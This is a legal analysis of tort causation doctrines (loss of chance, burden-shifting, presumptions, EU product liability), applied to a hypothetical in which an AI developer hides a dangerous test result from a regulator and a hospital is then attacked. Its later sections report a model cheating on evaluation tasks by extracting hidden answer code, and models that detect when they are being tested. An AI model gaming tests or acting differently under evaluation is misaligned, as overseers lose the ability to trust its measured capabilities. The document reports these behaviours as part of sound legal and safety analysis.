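*Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) cites a 2015 survey in which 24 states had adopted some version of the lost-chance doctrine, 17 had rejected it, and nine had not decided. North Carolina's highest court has since left the question to the legislature, and Hawaii's has said that its existing causation test can deal with the problem. The 24 include New York and Illinois but not California or Connecticut. This is unfortunate for the hospital, because courts in the latter two states have been the most willing to let patients sue over a company's failure to send reports to a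 regulator.

The hospital would also have to persuade a court to apply the doctrine outside medicine. Pressman mentions a product liability case from 1986, Marder v. G.D. Searle, in which a contraceptive device had raised a woman's risk of pelvic disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. The court did not apply loss of chance, and she received nothing.

Marshall gave several reasons for limiting the Massachusetts rule to medicine, and only some of them count against the hospital. Doctors have survival statistics, and patients rely on doctors to do everything reasonable to secure the best outcome. Nobody has similar statistics for regulators, and the hospital had no relationship with the developer. But Marshall also noted that patients often start with less than an even chance, so the all-or-nothing rule is especially likely to fail them. Victims who depend on a cautious regulator have the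 same problem. These victims are also much less able than the developer to prevent the harm, which was another of Marshall's reasons.

### Why English law refuses patients

Malcolm Gregg's doctor told him in 1994 that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving disease-free for ten years fell from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two.

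Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a disease follows physical laws, so there was a definite answer to whether Gregg would have been cured, even if medical science could not supply it. The burden of proof exists to deal with such gaps in knowledge. Human choices are different because the law treats people as free to choose. Hoffmann admitted that this was only part of the explanation, since a claimant can prove that someone would more likely than not have acted in a certain way, and must do so when that person is the claimant or the defendant. He concluded that the special rule for third parties rested on policy. He added that most successful claims involved financial loss, where a chance can resemble property, like a lottery ticket.

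Baroness Hale also distinguished money from bodily injury, since a chance of receiving money is the same kind of thing as money, only worth less, while a chance of keeping a leg is a different kind of thing from a leg. Her main concern was the effect on ordinary injury claims. If a lost leg is worth £100,000 and careful treatment had a 90% chance of saving it, the patient recovers £100,000 under the existing rule. Under loss of chance, that patient would recover £90,000, and someone with only a 20% chance would recover £20,000 instead of nothing. Hale expected trials and settlements to become more complicated for everyone. The majority thought Parliament should decide whether to make such a large change, with its costs for insurers and the National Health Service.

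Lord Nicholls, dissenting, found the existing rule arbitrary. A patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60% to 40% can win full compensation, but one whose chance falls from 40% to nothing cannot. He thought it wrong to compensate people for losing a financial opportunity but not for losing a chance of life.

Hoffmann's argument about physical laws is not a very convincing reason to treat the two groups differently, because a seller desperate for cash may be easier to predict than a tumour. Hale's worry about disrupting every injury claim is more serious, but it is a reason for caution, not a principled reason to treat money differently from health. Evans also thinks the reasons for largely excluding personal injury claims are inadequate.

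### Whether a regulator is more like a seller or a disease

A regulator deciding whether to hold back an AI model is an independent third party with discretion, like the seller in Allied Maples. The regulator never made that decision, so there is no existing choice for a court to find by examining the facts. Gregg's cancer, by contrast, was already in his body when he saw the doctor. On Hoffmann's reasoning about free choice, the hospital should therefore be able to recover for the lost chance that the regulator would have acted.

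The comparison would be weaker if a binding rule required the regulator to block the model, because a court would decide on the balance of probabilities whether the model met the rule's conditions.

The type of loss is a bigger problem for the hospital. Hale quoted the scholar Tony Weir, who treats property damage like personal injury, requiring the claimant to prove that the wrong probably caused it. The hospital would want to describe its loss as financial to come within Allied Maples. But English negligence law gives only limited protection against purely financial loss, usually where the defendant has taken responsibility for the claimant's interests, as a solicitor does for a client. Stressing the damaged computers may therefore make it easier for the hospital to establish a duty of care but harder to recover for a lost chance, while stressing lost revenue would have the opposite effect.

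If a patient died because the attack delayed treatment, the family might recover nothing for the patient losing a 42% chance of survival, even though the hospital recovered 42% of its lost income. Gregg does not quite settle the family's claim, because the patient's survival depended on an official's choice as well as on medicine. But the majority's concerns about personal injury law would apply just as strongly to this claim.

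The hospital's best argument comes from Nicholls's dissent, which said that a doctor's duty exists to promote the patient's prospects, so damages should reflect the prospects that the doctor destroyed. A duty to report a dangerous finding similarly gives an authority an opportunity to act. Reporting cannot guarantee any result, so a developer that breaches the duty always destroys a chance. The developer would reply that the opportunity belonged to the authority, not the hospital, whereas the solicitors in Allied Maples were working for the retailer that lost the chance.

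### What the hospital would recover

Under a simple application of loss of chance, the hospital would receive $42 million on the original probabilities. On the more favourable probabilities, which multiply to 0.576, it would receive $57.6 million instead of the $100 million available under the but-for test.

An English court following Allied Maples would first ask whose conduct each link in the causal chain depended on, so it would not necessarily treat every link as a chance.

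| Question about the counterfactual | What it depends on | How the court would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the regulator have ordered the developer to act? | An independent official | As a chance (0.7) |
| Would the developer have obeyed, and would its fix have worked? | The defendant and its technology | On the balance of probabilities |
| Could the criminals have got around the order? | Independent third parties | As a chance |
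| Would the criminals have found no substitute? | Independent third parties | As a chance (0.75) |
| Would the hospital have strengthened its network? | The claimant | On the balance of probabilities |

The second link, with a probability of 0.8 in the example, depends on both whether the developer would have complied with the order and whether the criminals could have evaded it. If the only real doubt was whether the developer's fix would have worked, the court would treat an 80% probability as proof and apply no discount. The award would then be 0.7 × 0.75 × $100 million = $52.5 million. If the doubt was about the criminals, the award would stay at $42 million. The same rule could hurt the hospital, which would receive nothing if the fix probably would not have worked.

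Compensation also depends on whether the developer would have fixed the model without an order. Under the but-for test, an even chance of this was enough to take the hospital's probability to 0.51. Under Hoffmann's account of the law, a court would have to decide on the balance of probabilities what the defendant itself would have done. An even chance does not meet that standard, so it would add nothing to the $42 million. But if an internal email raised that chance slightly above one half, the court would treat the fix as certain whenever the regulator did not act. The total probability would then become 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the compensation would rise by $18 million.

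Courts have recently added up alternative routes in a similar way. In Barrowfen v Patel, a property company lost years of rent because of a family dispute and its solicitors' negligence. Hailsham Chambers' *Barrowfen Properties Ltd v. Patel* (2025) explains that the judge found a 60% chance that building would have started in January 2015 and, if it had not, an 80% chance that it would have started in April 2016. The second route therefore added 80% of the remaining 40%, or 32%. The two routes had different values because the company would have collected rent for different periods.

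In Barrowfen, the Court of Appeal also decided how to account for benefits. The company eventually built a more valuable development, and the court subtracted this gain from the loss before applying the percentage. The solicitors wanted to subtract it afterwards, but the UK Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in December 2025 (*Barrowfen Properties Limited and another v Stevens & Bolton LLP*). If the hospital's repairs left it with a network worth $10 million more, the award would be 0.42 × $90 million = $37.8 million. The solicitors' method would give (0.42 × $100 million) − $10 million = $32 million.

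With the more favourable probabilities, the two sides would swap positions. The hospital would want the ordinary but-for test, which would give it $100 million, while the developer would want damages for loss of chance, which would be $57.6 million. English law favours the developer if the regulator counts as a third party. Estates Gazette explains that a claimant who shows a 65% chance gets 65% of the damages. In medical cases, the Massachusetts jury instructions, *Loss of Chance*, say that a jury may hold a defendant liable for either the death or the lost chance of survival, but not both.

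### The effect on developers over many cases

A single award may look unfair to either side, so it helps to compare the rules over many cases. Suppose 100 hospitals suffer separate attacks after developers conceal findings, and each hospital loses $100 million.

| Chance that an honest report would have prevented each attack | Losses the concealment caused | Damages under all-or-nothing | Proportional damages |
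|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | $4.2 billion | $0 | $4.2 billion |
| 0.576 | $5.76 billion | $10 billion | $5.76 billion |

Proportional damages equal the expected harm in both rows. Under the all-or-nothing rule, developers pay nothing for $4.2 billion of harm in the first row and pay $4.24 billion too much in the second. If the 100 cases were split evenly between the rows, the all-or-nothing total would be $5 billion, almost exactly the $4.98 billion of harm caused. But developers in the second group would pay all of it, and those in the first would have no financial reason to disclose, even though their silence caused $2.1 billion of losses.

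This matters most if nearly all cases fall on the same side of one half. Marshall warned that the all-or-nothing rule can make whole areas of medical practice immune from liability. If AI regulators usually hesitate to act, developers could be similarly immune from liability for concealment. They would also gain from lobbying to keep regulators weak, since a small fall in the chance of an order could eliminate their liability, whereas proportional damages would fall only gradually.

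Hale doubted that liability makes doctors careful, because they have professional duties and want to help their patients. A company deciding whether to delay a profitable release is probably more sensitive to cost. But proportional damages deter concealment only if victims discover it and sue. If a concealed finding had a 10% chance of leading to an attack and a successful claim, the expected cost of a $42 million award would be $4.2 million, which a developer might willingly pay to avoid a long delay.

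### Objections to paying for chances

Marshall answered the frequent criticism that lost chances are speculative by distinguishing the size of a probability from how confidently an expert can estimate it. A 49% chance of survival based on good data is no more speculative than a 51% chance based on the same data. This answer works well for cancer survival, but less well for predicting the decisions of an AI regulator with almost no record. Pressman proposes a speculativeness standard that courts would apply case by case. A claim over concealment in 2026 might well fail it, while one brought after regulators had decided a few dozen cases might pass.

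Courts tolerate a lot of guesswork once a claimant has proved an injury. In CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals (2026), the UK Supreme Court allowed a child who had suffered a brain injury at birth to claim the earnings lost in the years the child would not live. According to Legal Futures' *Supreme Court extends ‘lost years’ damages to young children*, Lady Rose dissented partly because such losses are speculative. Liability was admitted and the case concerned only the amount of damages, so it would not help the hospital prove causation. But the decision weakens the argument that courts cannot estimate uncertain events.

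Roubik also objected that if the lost chance is itself the injury, a patient who lost part of their chance of survival but lived anyway would have a claim despite suffering no physical harm. In the AI case, every hospital in the country could say that the developer's silence had put it at greater risk. The simplest reply is to require that the feared harm happened. The hospital that the criminals attacked would meet this requirement. The requirement fits better with Roubik's preferred approach, which treats the final harm, rather than the lost chance, as the injury and reduces damages to reflect the doubt about causation.

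Some victims would also receive less than they do now. Hale thought this would leave most ordinary injury claimants worse off. Pressman accepts the reduction and would apply proportional damages to all torts, arguing that full compensation for a probable cause makes defendants pay for some harm they did not do. A compromise would let victims claim in full when the probability of causation is above one half and in proportion when it is below. Hale objected that defendants would then pay in full for harm they probably caused and in part for harm they probably did not. With 50 cases from each row of the table, developers would pay $7.1 billion for $4.98 billion of harm, which supports her objection. A legislature might accept that for companies that deliberately hide dangers, but the payments would be a penalty as well as compensation.

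Finally, judges have no agreed method for setting the probability. Gatehouse Chambers reports that in Bugsby v LGIM (2022), the judge multiplied a 90% chance by a 40% chance and rounded the result to 35%. Deka Chambers' *Crystal ball gazing* (2016) describes a case in which multiplication gave 16%, but the judge looked at the deal as a whole and chose 50%. On a $100 million loss, the difference would be $34 million. The parties can be even further apart. Burness Paull's *Gough v Cannons Law Practice* describes a 161-page Scottish decision about pilots' lost employment claims. The pilots put their chances at 80%, and the law firm put them at 20% or less.

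A judge applying the all-or-nothing rule still has to estimate whether the probability is above one half. Near that line, small errors change the award far more than they would under a proportional rule. Raising the estimate from 0.49 to 0.51 adds $100 million to an all-or-nothing award and $2 million to a proportional one. The all-or-nothing rule is easier to apply when the probability is clearly above or below one half, since nobody needs to choose between 0.1 and 0.2, but concealment claims will rarely be that clear.

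The defendant also causes much of the uncertainty. Burnett notes that without loss of chance, negligent solicitors could too easily escape liability when the witnesses and documents from the original claim have disappeared. Similarly, a developer that hides a finding prevents the regulator from making the decision that would have settled the question. Proportional damages stop this uncertainty from defeating the hospital's claim completely, but the developer still benefits because every doubt about what the regulator would have done reduces the award.

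## Shifting the burden of proof to the party that concealed

A *burden-shifting* rule, a stronger remedy than proportional damages, makes the developer resolve the doubts about the regulator. Once the hospital has proved certain facts, the developer must disprove causation or lose the case.

The argument for shifting the burden of proof has two premises. The first is that nobody can know how the regulator would have responded, because the developer concealed the finding. The second is that a wrongdoer should not benefit from uncertainty it wrongfully created. If both are true, it seems the developer should have to prove that an honest report would not have prevented the attack.

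### Whether the concealment created the uncertainty

The developer would reply that officials have discretion, so their decision would have been uncertain even with a full report. That is true before the decision, but a trial would come after it. If the developer had reported the finding, the regulator would have either acted or not, and everyone would know which by the time of any trial, so the probability of action would be 1 or 0 instead of 0.7.

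A better objection is that the premise would shift the burden of proof on causation to the defendant in every negligence case, because every wrong prevents people from observing what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a speeding car had been travelling at a lawful speed, yet the injured pedestrian normally still has to prove that the speed made a difference.

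The premise therefore needs a limit, and a California drowning case suggests one. In June 1961 Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs. The law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign saying there was none, and it had done neither. Nobody saw the drownings, so the family could not show how they happened. A jury found for the motel.

In the Supreme Court of California's *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), Justice Tobriner ordered a new trial at which the motel would have to prove that the absence of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard's main job is to rescue swimmers, but an attentive one also sees what happens to them. The motel had therefore deprived the family of a witness as well as a rescuer, and the gap in the evidence was a foreseeable result of its negligence. Unlike a speed limit, a duty to report to a regulator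 also serves to produce evidence, because its purpose is to give an official facts on which to base a decision.

The motel in Haft argued that a sign would have satisfied the law and would have made no difference, since anyone could see there was no lifeguard. The motel had provided neither a sign nor a lifeguard, and the court refused to let it limit its liability by pointing to the cheaper option. A developer that reported nothing would similarly struggle to argue that it could have complied with one bland sentence.

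But beyond a gap in the evidence, the family had to show that the known facts "strongly suggest" a competent lifeguard would have saved the swimmers. The hospital's probability of 0.7 for the regulator might meet that condition, but its probability of 0.42 for the whole chain probably would not.

California's judges have also been less willing to shift the burden of proof when criminals caused the injury. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400*, men attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex that allegedly had too little security. The Supreme Court of California left the burden with her, and she lost because she could not show that guards or working gates would have prevented the attack. The hospital would face the same difficulty in showing that the criminals would not have found another model.

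### Whether the wrongdoer should bear all of the doubt

The second premise is attractive, but it does not establish how far the burden should shift. If officials would have ignored an honest report, a burden-shifting rule may give the hospital $100 million for a loss it would have suffered anyway. Someone has to bear the risk of error, and the court in Haft chose the motel because it was at fault and the swimmers' family was not. That reasoning is stronger against an executive who removed a test result than against an employee who forgot to attach an appendix.

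Another common reason for shifting the burden is that the defendant has the evidence. The Supreme Court of California relied partly on this reason in a case about failed brakes. The same reason would justify making the developer prove that its own fix would not have worked. It is a weaker reason for making the developer prove what officials would have done, because officials work for neither party.

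### A warning that a doctor never received

The Supreme Court of Canada has gone further than Haft. Susan Hollis received silicone breast implants in British Columbia in 1983. One later ruptured, and she eventually needed a double mastectomy. The manufacturer, Dow Corning, had received dozens of reports of unexplained ruptures but had not adequately warned surgeons. Dow argued that Hollis had not proved that her surgeon would have passed on a better warning.

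In *Hollis v. Dow Corning Corp. et al* (1995), five of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges held that Hollis did not have to prove that her doctor would have passed on an adequate warning about her implants. Justice La Forest reasoned that a manufacturer relying on the learned intermediary doctrine still owes its duty to the patient. If it tells the doctor too little, it cannot escape liability by arguing that the doctor might have kept quiet anyway. Hollis still had to show that she would have refused the implants if warned, and the majority accepted her evidence that she would have.

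Justice Sopinka, joined by Justice McLachlin, dissented. They thought a patient should have to prove each step between the wrong and the injury, including what the doctor would have done. They also wanted to ask whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would have refused, because an injured patient will naturally say she would have.

The majority did more than shift the burden, because Dow would have lost even if it had proved that the surgeon would have said nothing. Applied to the hospital, this rule would set the regulator link at 1 and forbid the developer to dispute it, which would be absurd if the regulator had no power to stop a release. As in Conklin, the reasoning also fits someone who only passes on a warning better than a regulator that must decide what to do.

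The decision has had limited influence in California. Himes (2022), in *Motion for Judicial Notice*, asked the state's supreme court to consider it in a suit over electroconvulsive therapy. In 2024 the court held that a patient could win by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person would then have declined the treatment. The patient therefore still had to prove what the doctor would have done.

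### The heeding presumption

Many American courts presume that users would have heeded an adequate warning. This presumption gets the plaintiff's case to a jury and in effect leaves the manufacturer to disprove causation, according to Jotwell. Geistfeld (1997), in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, found that most courts presumed causation in such cases, and argued that sellers would otherwise have too little incentive to warn.

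A manufacturer can rebut the presumption by showing that the user never read the warnings provided, already knew of the danger, or kept taking the same risk after learning about it. In drug cases, the prescribing doctor may testify that a stronger warning would not have changed the prescription.

The hospital has a stronger argument if the presumed reader is the regulator rather than the criminals, because a court could reasonably assume that officials would have read a mandatory report and taken it seriously. It is less clear what they would have done next. Someone who heeds a label against mixing two chemicals keeps them apart, but a regulator that heeds a report about a dangerous model might order the developer to withhold the model, ask for more tests, or send a letter expressing concern. The presumption would therefore establish that the regulator would have paid attention, but not that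 it would have acted in time.

### Inferring causation from the kind of carelessness

Judge Guido Calabresi developed a broader argument in two cases that did not involve regulators' decisions. In 1989 a naval hospital pharmacy in Connecticut mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take 1,600 milligrams a day of the drug Danocrine, twice the maximum dose. She developed a rare lung disease and died in 1991. The government admitted negligence, but so few people had taken such an overdose that there were no statistics on its effects. Even if the drug had caused the disease, the proper dose might have caused it too.

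In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi of the Second Circuit upheld an award of just over $1 million in a case about an excessive prescribed dose. Doctors must not exceed approved doses because larger ones are more likely to cause side effects. When an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. The defendant must then produce evidence that the carelessness was not the cause. The court traced this idea to a 1920 case about a nighttime collision with a vehicle that had no lights. Its driver could have rebutted the inference by showing that a full moon had made lights unnecessary.

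*Self-Proving Causation* (Abraham, 2013) called *Zuchowicz* the most provocative decision of its kind. But the husband also had direct evidence from a lung specialist, who testified that the timing of the illness pointed to the overdose as the cause.

Calabresi had less evidence of causation in the Second Circuit's *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999). Luis Liriano, who was 17 and had been on the job for a week, injured his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the safety guard. The machine carried no warning to use it only with the guard. Liriano offered no evidence that he or his employer would have followed such a warning. Calabresi held that Liriano did not need any, because failing to warn has a strong tendency to cause this type of injury and the manufacturer had not shown that this case was unusual. The jury had assigned 5% of the liability to the manufacturer and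 95% to the employer.

Bowbeer, a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran called the decision an unfortunate expansion of liability that defied common sense. The decision also may not be a reliable account of New York law. Bexis lists state appeals decisions that require the plaintiff to prove that a better warning would have made a difference, and Mondaq's *Does New York Law Contain a Heeding Presumption* describes the continuing disagreement.

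The hospital could argue that the law forbids concealment because it makes attacks like this one more likely, so a court should infer that concealment contributed to the attack. The developer could rebut that inference by proving that the regulator already knew of the danger or had no power to act. The inference is also only as strong as the tendency of concealment to lead to attacks. Doctors have long experience of excessive doses harming patients, but nobody has comparable experience of unreported test results leading to attacks. The hospital would have the best chance in Connecticut, where the state supreme court has accepted that a manufacturer's duty to warn can include telling a regulator.

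### Destroyed evidence

Courts are most willing to presume against a party that has destroyed evidence. In the English case Armory v Delamirie (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not return them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the setting.

Modern American rules are more cautious. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If its failure to do so causes records to be lost for good and harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. But the party must have meant to deprive its opponent of the records before the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party.

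If the developer deleted its test logs after the attack to keep them from the hospital, a court could presume that the logs showed the model was dangerous. That presumption would establish what an honest report should have contained, but not how the regulator would have responded to it, because there was never any record of that response for the developer to destroy.

The California case Galanek v. Wismar (1999) comes closer to filling this gap. A lawyer failed to preserve a client's wrecked car, which the client needed in order to sue the manufacturer. When the client sued the lawyer instead, the court made the lawyer prove that the claim against the manufacturer would have failed anyway. However, the lawyer was working for the client, while the developer had no such relationship with the hospital.

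### Increasing the risk of harm

English courts sometimes let a claimant win without proving that the defendant probably caused the injury. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), three men had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after inhaling asbestos dust in different workplaces. Scientists could not show which employer's dust was responsible, because a single fibre might have caused the cancer. Under the but-for test, each employer could blame the others, and all would escape liability. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk of the disease.

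The rule has since become very generous to claimants. In 2006 the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament quickly restored full liability for mesothelioma. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied the rule to a single employer whose asbestos dust had raised a woman's risk by 18%, from the 24 cases per million caused by asbestos in the general environment to 28.39. The employer was liable for all of her illness, although there was only about a 15% chance that its dust had caused it (4.39 ÷ 28.39).

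The hospital would win easily on the same approach. An honest report would have reduced its probability of suffering the loss from 1 to 0.58, so the concealment increased the risk by 72% (1 ÷ 0.58 = 1.72), four times the increase in Sienkiewicz.

However, an English court would be very unlikely to apply the Fairchild rule. Lord Rodger said in Fairchild that the rule was for cases where only scientific investigation could establish the cause and the science was not yet advanced enough to do so. Biology will never be able to show what an official would have decided. The competing causes must also work in substantially the same way. The House of Lords had earlier refused to help a premature baby who went blind after doctors gave too much oxygen, because four other conditions might have caused the blindness. And in Gregg v Scott, as Fordham recounts in *Loss of Chance*, Lord Hoffmann declined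 to extend Fairchild to every wrong that may have caused an injury.

Several of the judges in Sienkiewicz regretted the result, and Lady Hale said that Fairchild had "kicked open the hornets' nest", so they are unlikely to want a second exception for AI.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) contains presumptions of this kind. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so a model released earlier that year would normally fall outside it.

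Article 9 deals with access to evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. Article 10 then sets out several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut:

- The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that type of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
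- The court presumes that a proven defect caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typical of that defect.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what it cannot fully prove is likely.

None of these presumptions concerns what a regulator would have done, because the causal link in Article 10 is between the defect and the harm, and the court only has to compare the model with a safer one. A developer therefore faces a presumption of defect for hiding a test result from the court, but not for hiding it from the AI Office. The victim might argue that failing to report breaches a mandatory safety requirement, but that presumption applies when the product itself does not comply, and an incomplete report is a fault in the developer's conduct.

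Like other claims over a defective design, a claim under the Directive does not depend on the regulatory counterfactual. The hospital cannot bring one, because only individuals can claim for their own losses and the Directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient injured by the attack could sue, demand the hidden test result under Article 9, and use it to show that the model was defective.

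An earlier proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, came closer to addressing the hospital's problem. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a developer's fault and what its AI system did or failed to do. In principle, the presumption could have covered every step between the two, including an official's response. But the proposal's introductory recitals gave failure to file documents with an authority as an example of a fault that would not trigger the presumption. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

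### A presumption that the regulator would have acted

No existing doctrine fits the hospital's case well, but a court or legislature could draw on existing doctrines to create a narrower rule. If the developer concealed a finding that it had to report, the court would presume that the regulator would have acted on it before release. The presumption would cover only the regulator's response, the point on which the concealment destroyed the best evidence. The hospital would still have to prove that the regulator's order would have worked and that the criminals would have found no substitute.

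The presumption's effect depends on what the developer must do to rebut it. In many American courts, a presumption disappears once the other side produces some contrary evidence. Other presumptions stand unless the other side proves them wrong.

| Rule | What the developer must show | Result with the example's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Nothing | 0.42, so the hospital loses |
| Presumption that contrary evidence removes | Some evidence that officials would not have acted | Back to 0.42, so the hospital loses |
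| Presumption the developer must disprove | Officials probably would not have acted | It fails at 0.3. The total becomes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the hospital wins |
| Burden on causation as a whole | An honest report probably would not have prevented the loss | It succeeds at 0.58, so the hospital loses |

The last row is surprising because the presumption about one link helps the hospital more than making the developer disprove the whole of causation, which sounds harsher. The presumption replaces a probability of 0.7 with an established fact. A burden of proof matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing, and if the court accepts the figures in the example, the developer can prove that the loss would probably have happened anyway. In a real case, where nobody could put a reliable figure on any link, the broader rule might be just as valuable.

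The developer's best rebuttal would be that the regulator had no legal power to act, which would defeat the presumption under the three American state laws. The developer could also show that officials already had the same finding from another source and did nothing, or that they had repeatedly allowed similar models after reading honest reports. General evidence that the agency was slow or short of staff should count for less unless it shows that nobody would have dealt with this report in time. A legislature could require especially strong proof, as the Supreme Court does when a drug manufacturer claims that the FDA would have rejected a warning.

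Under this version, liability still jumps suddenly, as it does under the all-or-nothing rule. If the probability of the regulator link were 0.51, the developer could not disprove the link and would owe $100 million, although an honest report had only a 31% chance of preventing the attack (0.51 × 0.6). At 0.49, the developer would rebut the presumption and owe nothing.

### When the finding was weak

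The presumption is hardest to justify when the hidden result was not very alarming. Suppose the model completed only the first few steps of the simulated attack, and the probability that the regulator would have acted was 0.1. An honest report would have had a 6% chance of preventing the $100 million loss (0.1 × 0.6), so the concealment caused about $6 million of expected harm. If the regulator were established, the developer could easily rebut the presumption by citing its past decisions. A new regulator has no such decisions, so the developer might have to pay the full $100 million. The rule would therefore be most severe while AI regulators are new and judges know least about how they behave.

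A presumption this severe would encourage over-reporting. It would also discourage voluntary testing, because it applies only to findings a developer already has. But the ordinary rule may give developers too little reason to report, a kind of distortion Shavell analysed in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (1983).

The most sensible limit is to make the hospital prove first that the finding was serious, much as the family in Haft had to show that a lifeguard would probably have helped. A fair test would be whether the result crossed a danger threshold in the developer's own safety framework, because the developer would have decided before the attack that such a result called for extra safeguards. Some developers might then write vaguer thresholds, so a court could also apply the presumption where someone deliberately removed the result to avoid the regulator's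 attention, whatever the framework said.

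## Uncertain evaluations and the acts of third parties

A presumption limited to serious findings works only if a court can tell how serious a finding was, and AI evaluations often leave that uncertain. The developer will argue that this uncertainty would have kept officials from acting, and that other people did the damage. It may also argue that the danger it hid was not the one that harmed the hospital.

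### How much a score depends on the test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

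METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

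A developer could send a regulator only the figure of 11.3 hours. That figure would be true and come from the evaluator's usual method, but officials would not learn that scoring the same runs another way gives a result more than 20 times as high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that reports state which version of the system the testers used, in what environment, how they drew out its abilities, what counted as success, and what assumptions connect the test to a real danger. This advice from researchers is not law, but a court could use it as evidence of what a careful report contains.

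Testers also get different results from the same model depending on how they prompt it, which tools they provide and how long they let it work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which these choices affected some results much more than the model version did. A model may therefore score low only because the testers didn't try very hard, and criminals who expect to extort millions of dollars from a hospital may try harder than a tester who has a week to finish.

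A model can also score badly because it refuses to help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered the scores on several biological tests, so the company took some results from an earlier version without safeguards, though that version also refused occasionally. Updating the software for one virology test reversed the order of two older models. Claude Opus 5 had beaten Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56, but on the updated test it lost by 0.55 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and a regulator that relied on them to decide which model to restrict would be making a mistake.

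Some models can detect when they are being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### From a test score to a real attack

Even a reliable score may be a poor guide to the harm a model would do in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the *evaluation gap*. Scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real tasks are more complicated than tests. They can also understate the danger if criminals combine the model with tools or skills that the testers never tried.

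The gap is especially wide in biology, because nobody can safely check whether a plan for a weapon would work. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past security checks at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic increasingly doubts that the results show whether the designs would work biologically, and plans to drop the test. The automatic grading may reject approaches that could work and pass designs that would not.

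Evaluation results can remain uncertain even when human experts do the rating. Three chemistry experts rated how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped them with weapons scenarios. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it zero out of four. If experts on one panel disagree that much, the two sides in a lawsuit will easily find experts who contradict each other.

Cyber tests can be more conclusive because testers can attack real software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

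The finding in the hospital example is less conclusive than a working attack on real software, because the model attacked a simulated network. But the finding is more informative than a biological test score, because the steps the model completed resemble those of a real attack.

### How doubt about a test helps and hurts the developer

The developer would argue that officials would have called the result inconclusive and allowed the release. If this lowered the probability of an order from 0.7 to 0.2, the probability that an honest report would have saved the hospital would fall from 0.42 to 0.12 (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75).

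The developer's argument that the result was unreliable makes the omission harder to excuse, because an honest report would have included both the result and the reasons for doubting it. Officials would then have decided what to make of them, but the developer made that decision for them by leaving the result out. The developer also cannot easily dismiss its tests as unreliable if it used the same tests to assure the public that the model was safe.

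In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which funded research to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The comparison is a warning about incentives and does not prove that AI developers have done the same. A court can partly separate honest doubts from convenient ones by checking when they first appeared. If the engineers wrote down their reservations before the release, officials might well have shared them. If the reservations first appear in an expert report written for the trial, they are more likely to reflect the needs of the lawsuit than flaws in the test.

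Doubt might also have led the regulator to ask for more testing. Suppose the probability of an immediate order was 0.2. Without one, the regulator would have requested more tests with probability 0.75, the tests would have confirmed the danger with probability 0.8, and the regulator would then have acted with probability 0.9. The possibility of further testing adds 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432 to the probability of an order, raising it from 0.2 to 0.632. The overall probability becomes 0.38. The hospital still loses under the but-for test, but a court that compensated lost chances would award $38 million instead of $12 million.

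This calculation assumes that the release would have waited for the extra tests. Under the EU's AI Act, it might not have.

### A crossed threshold and an ambiguous result

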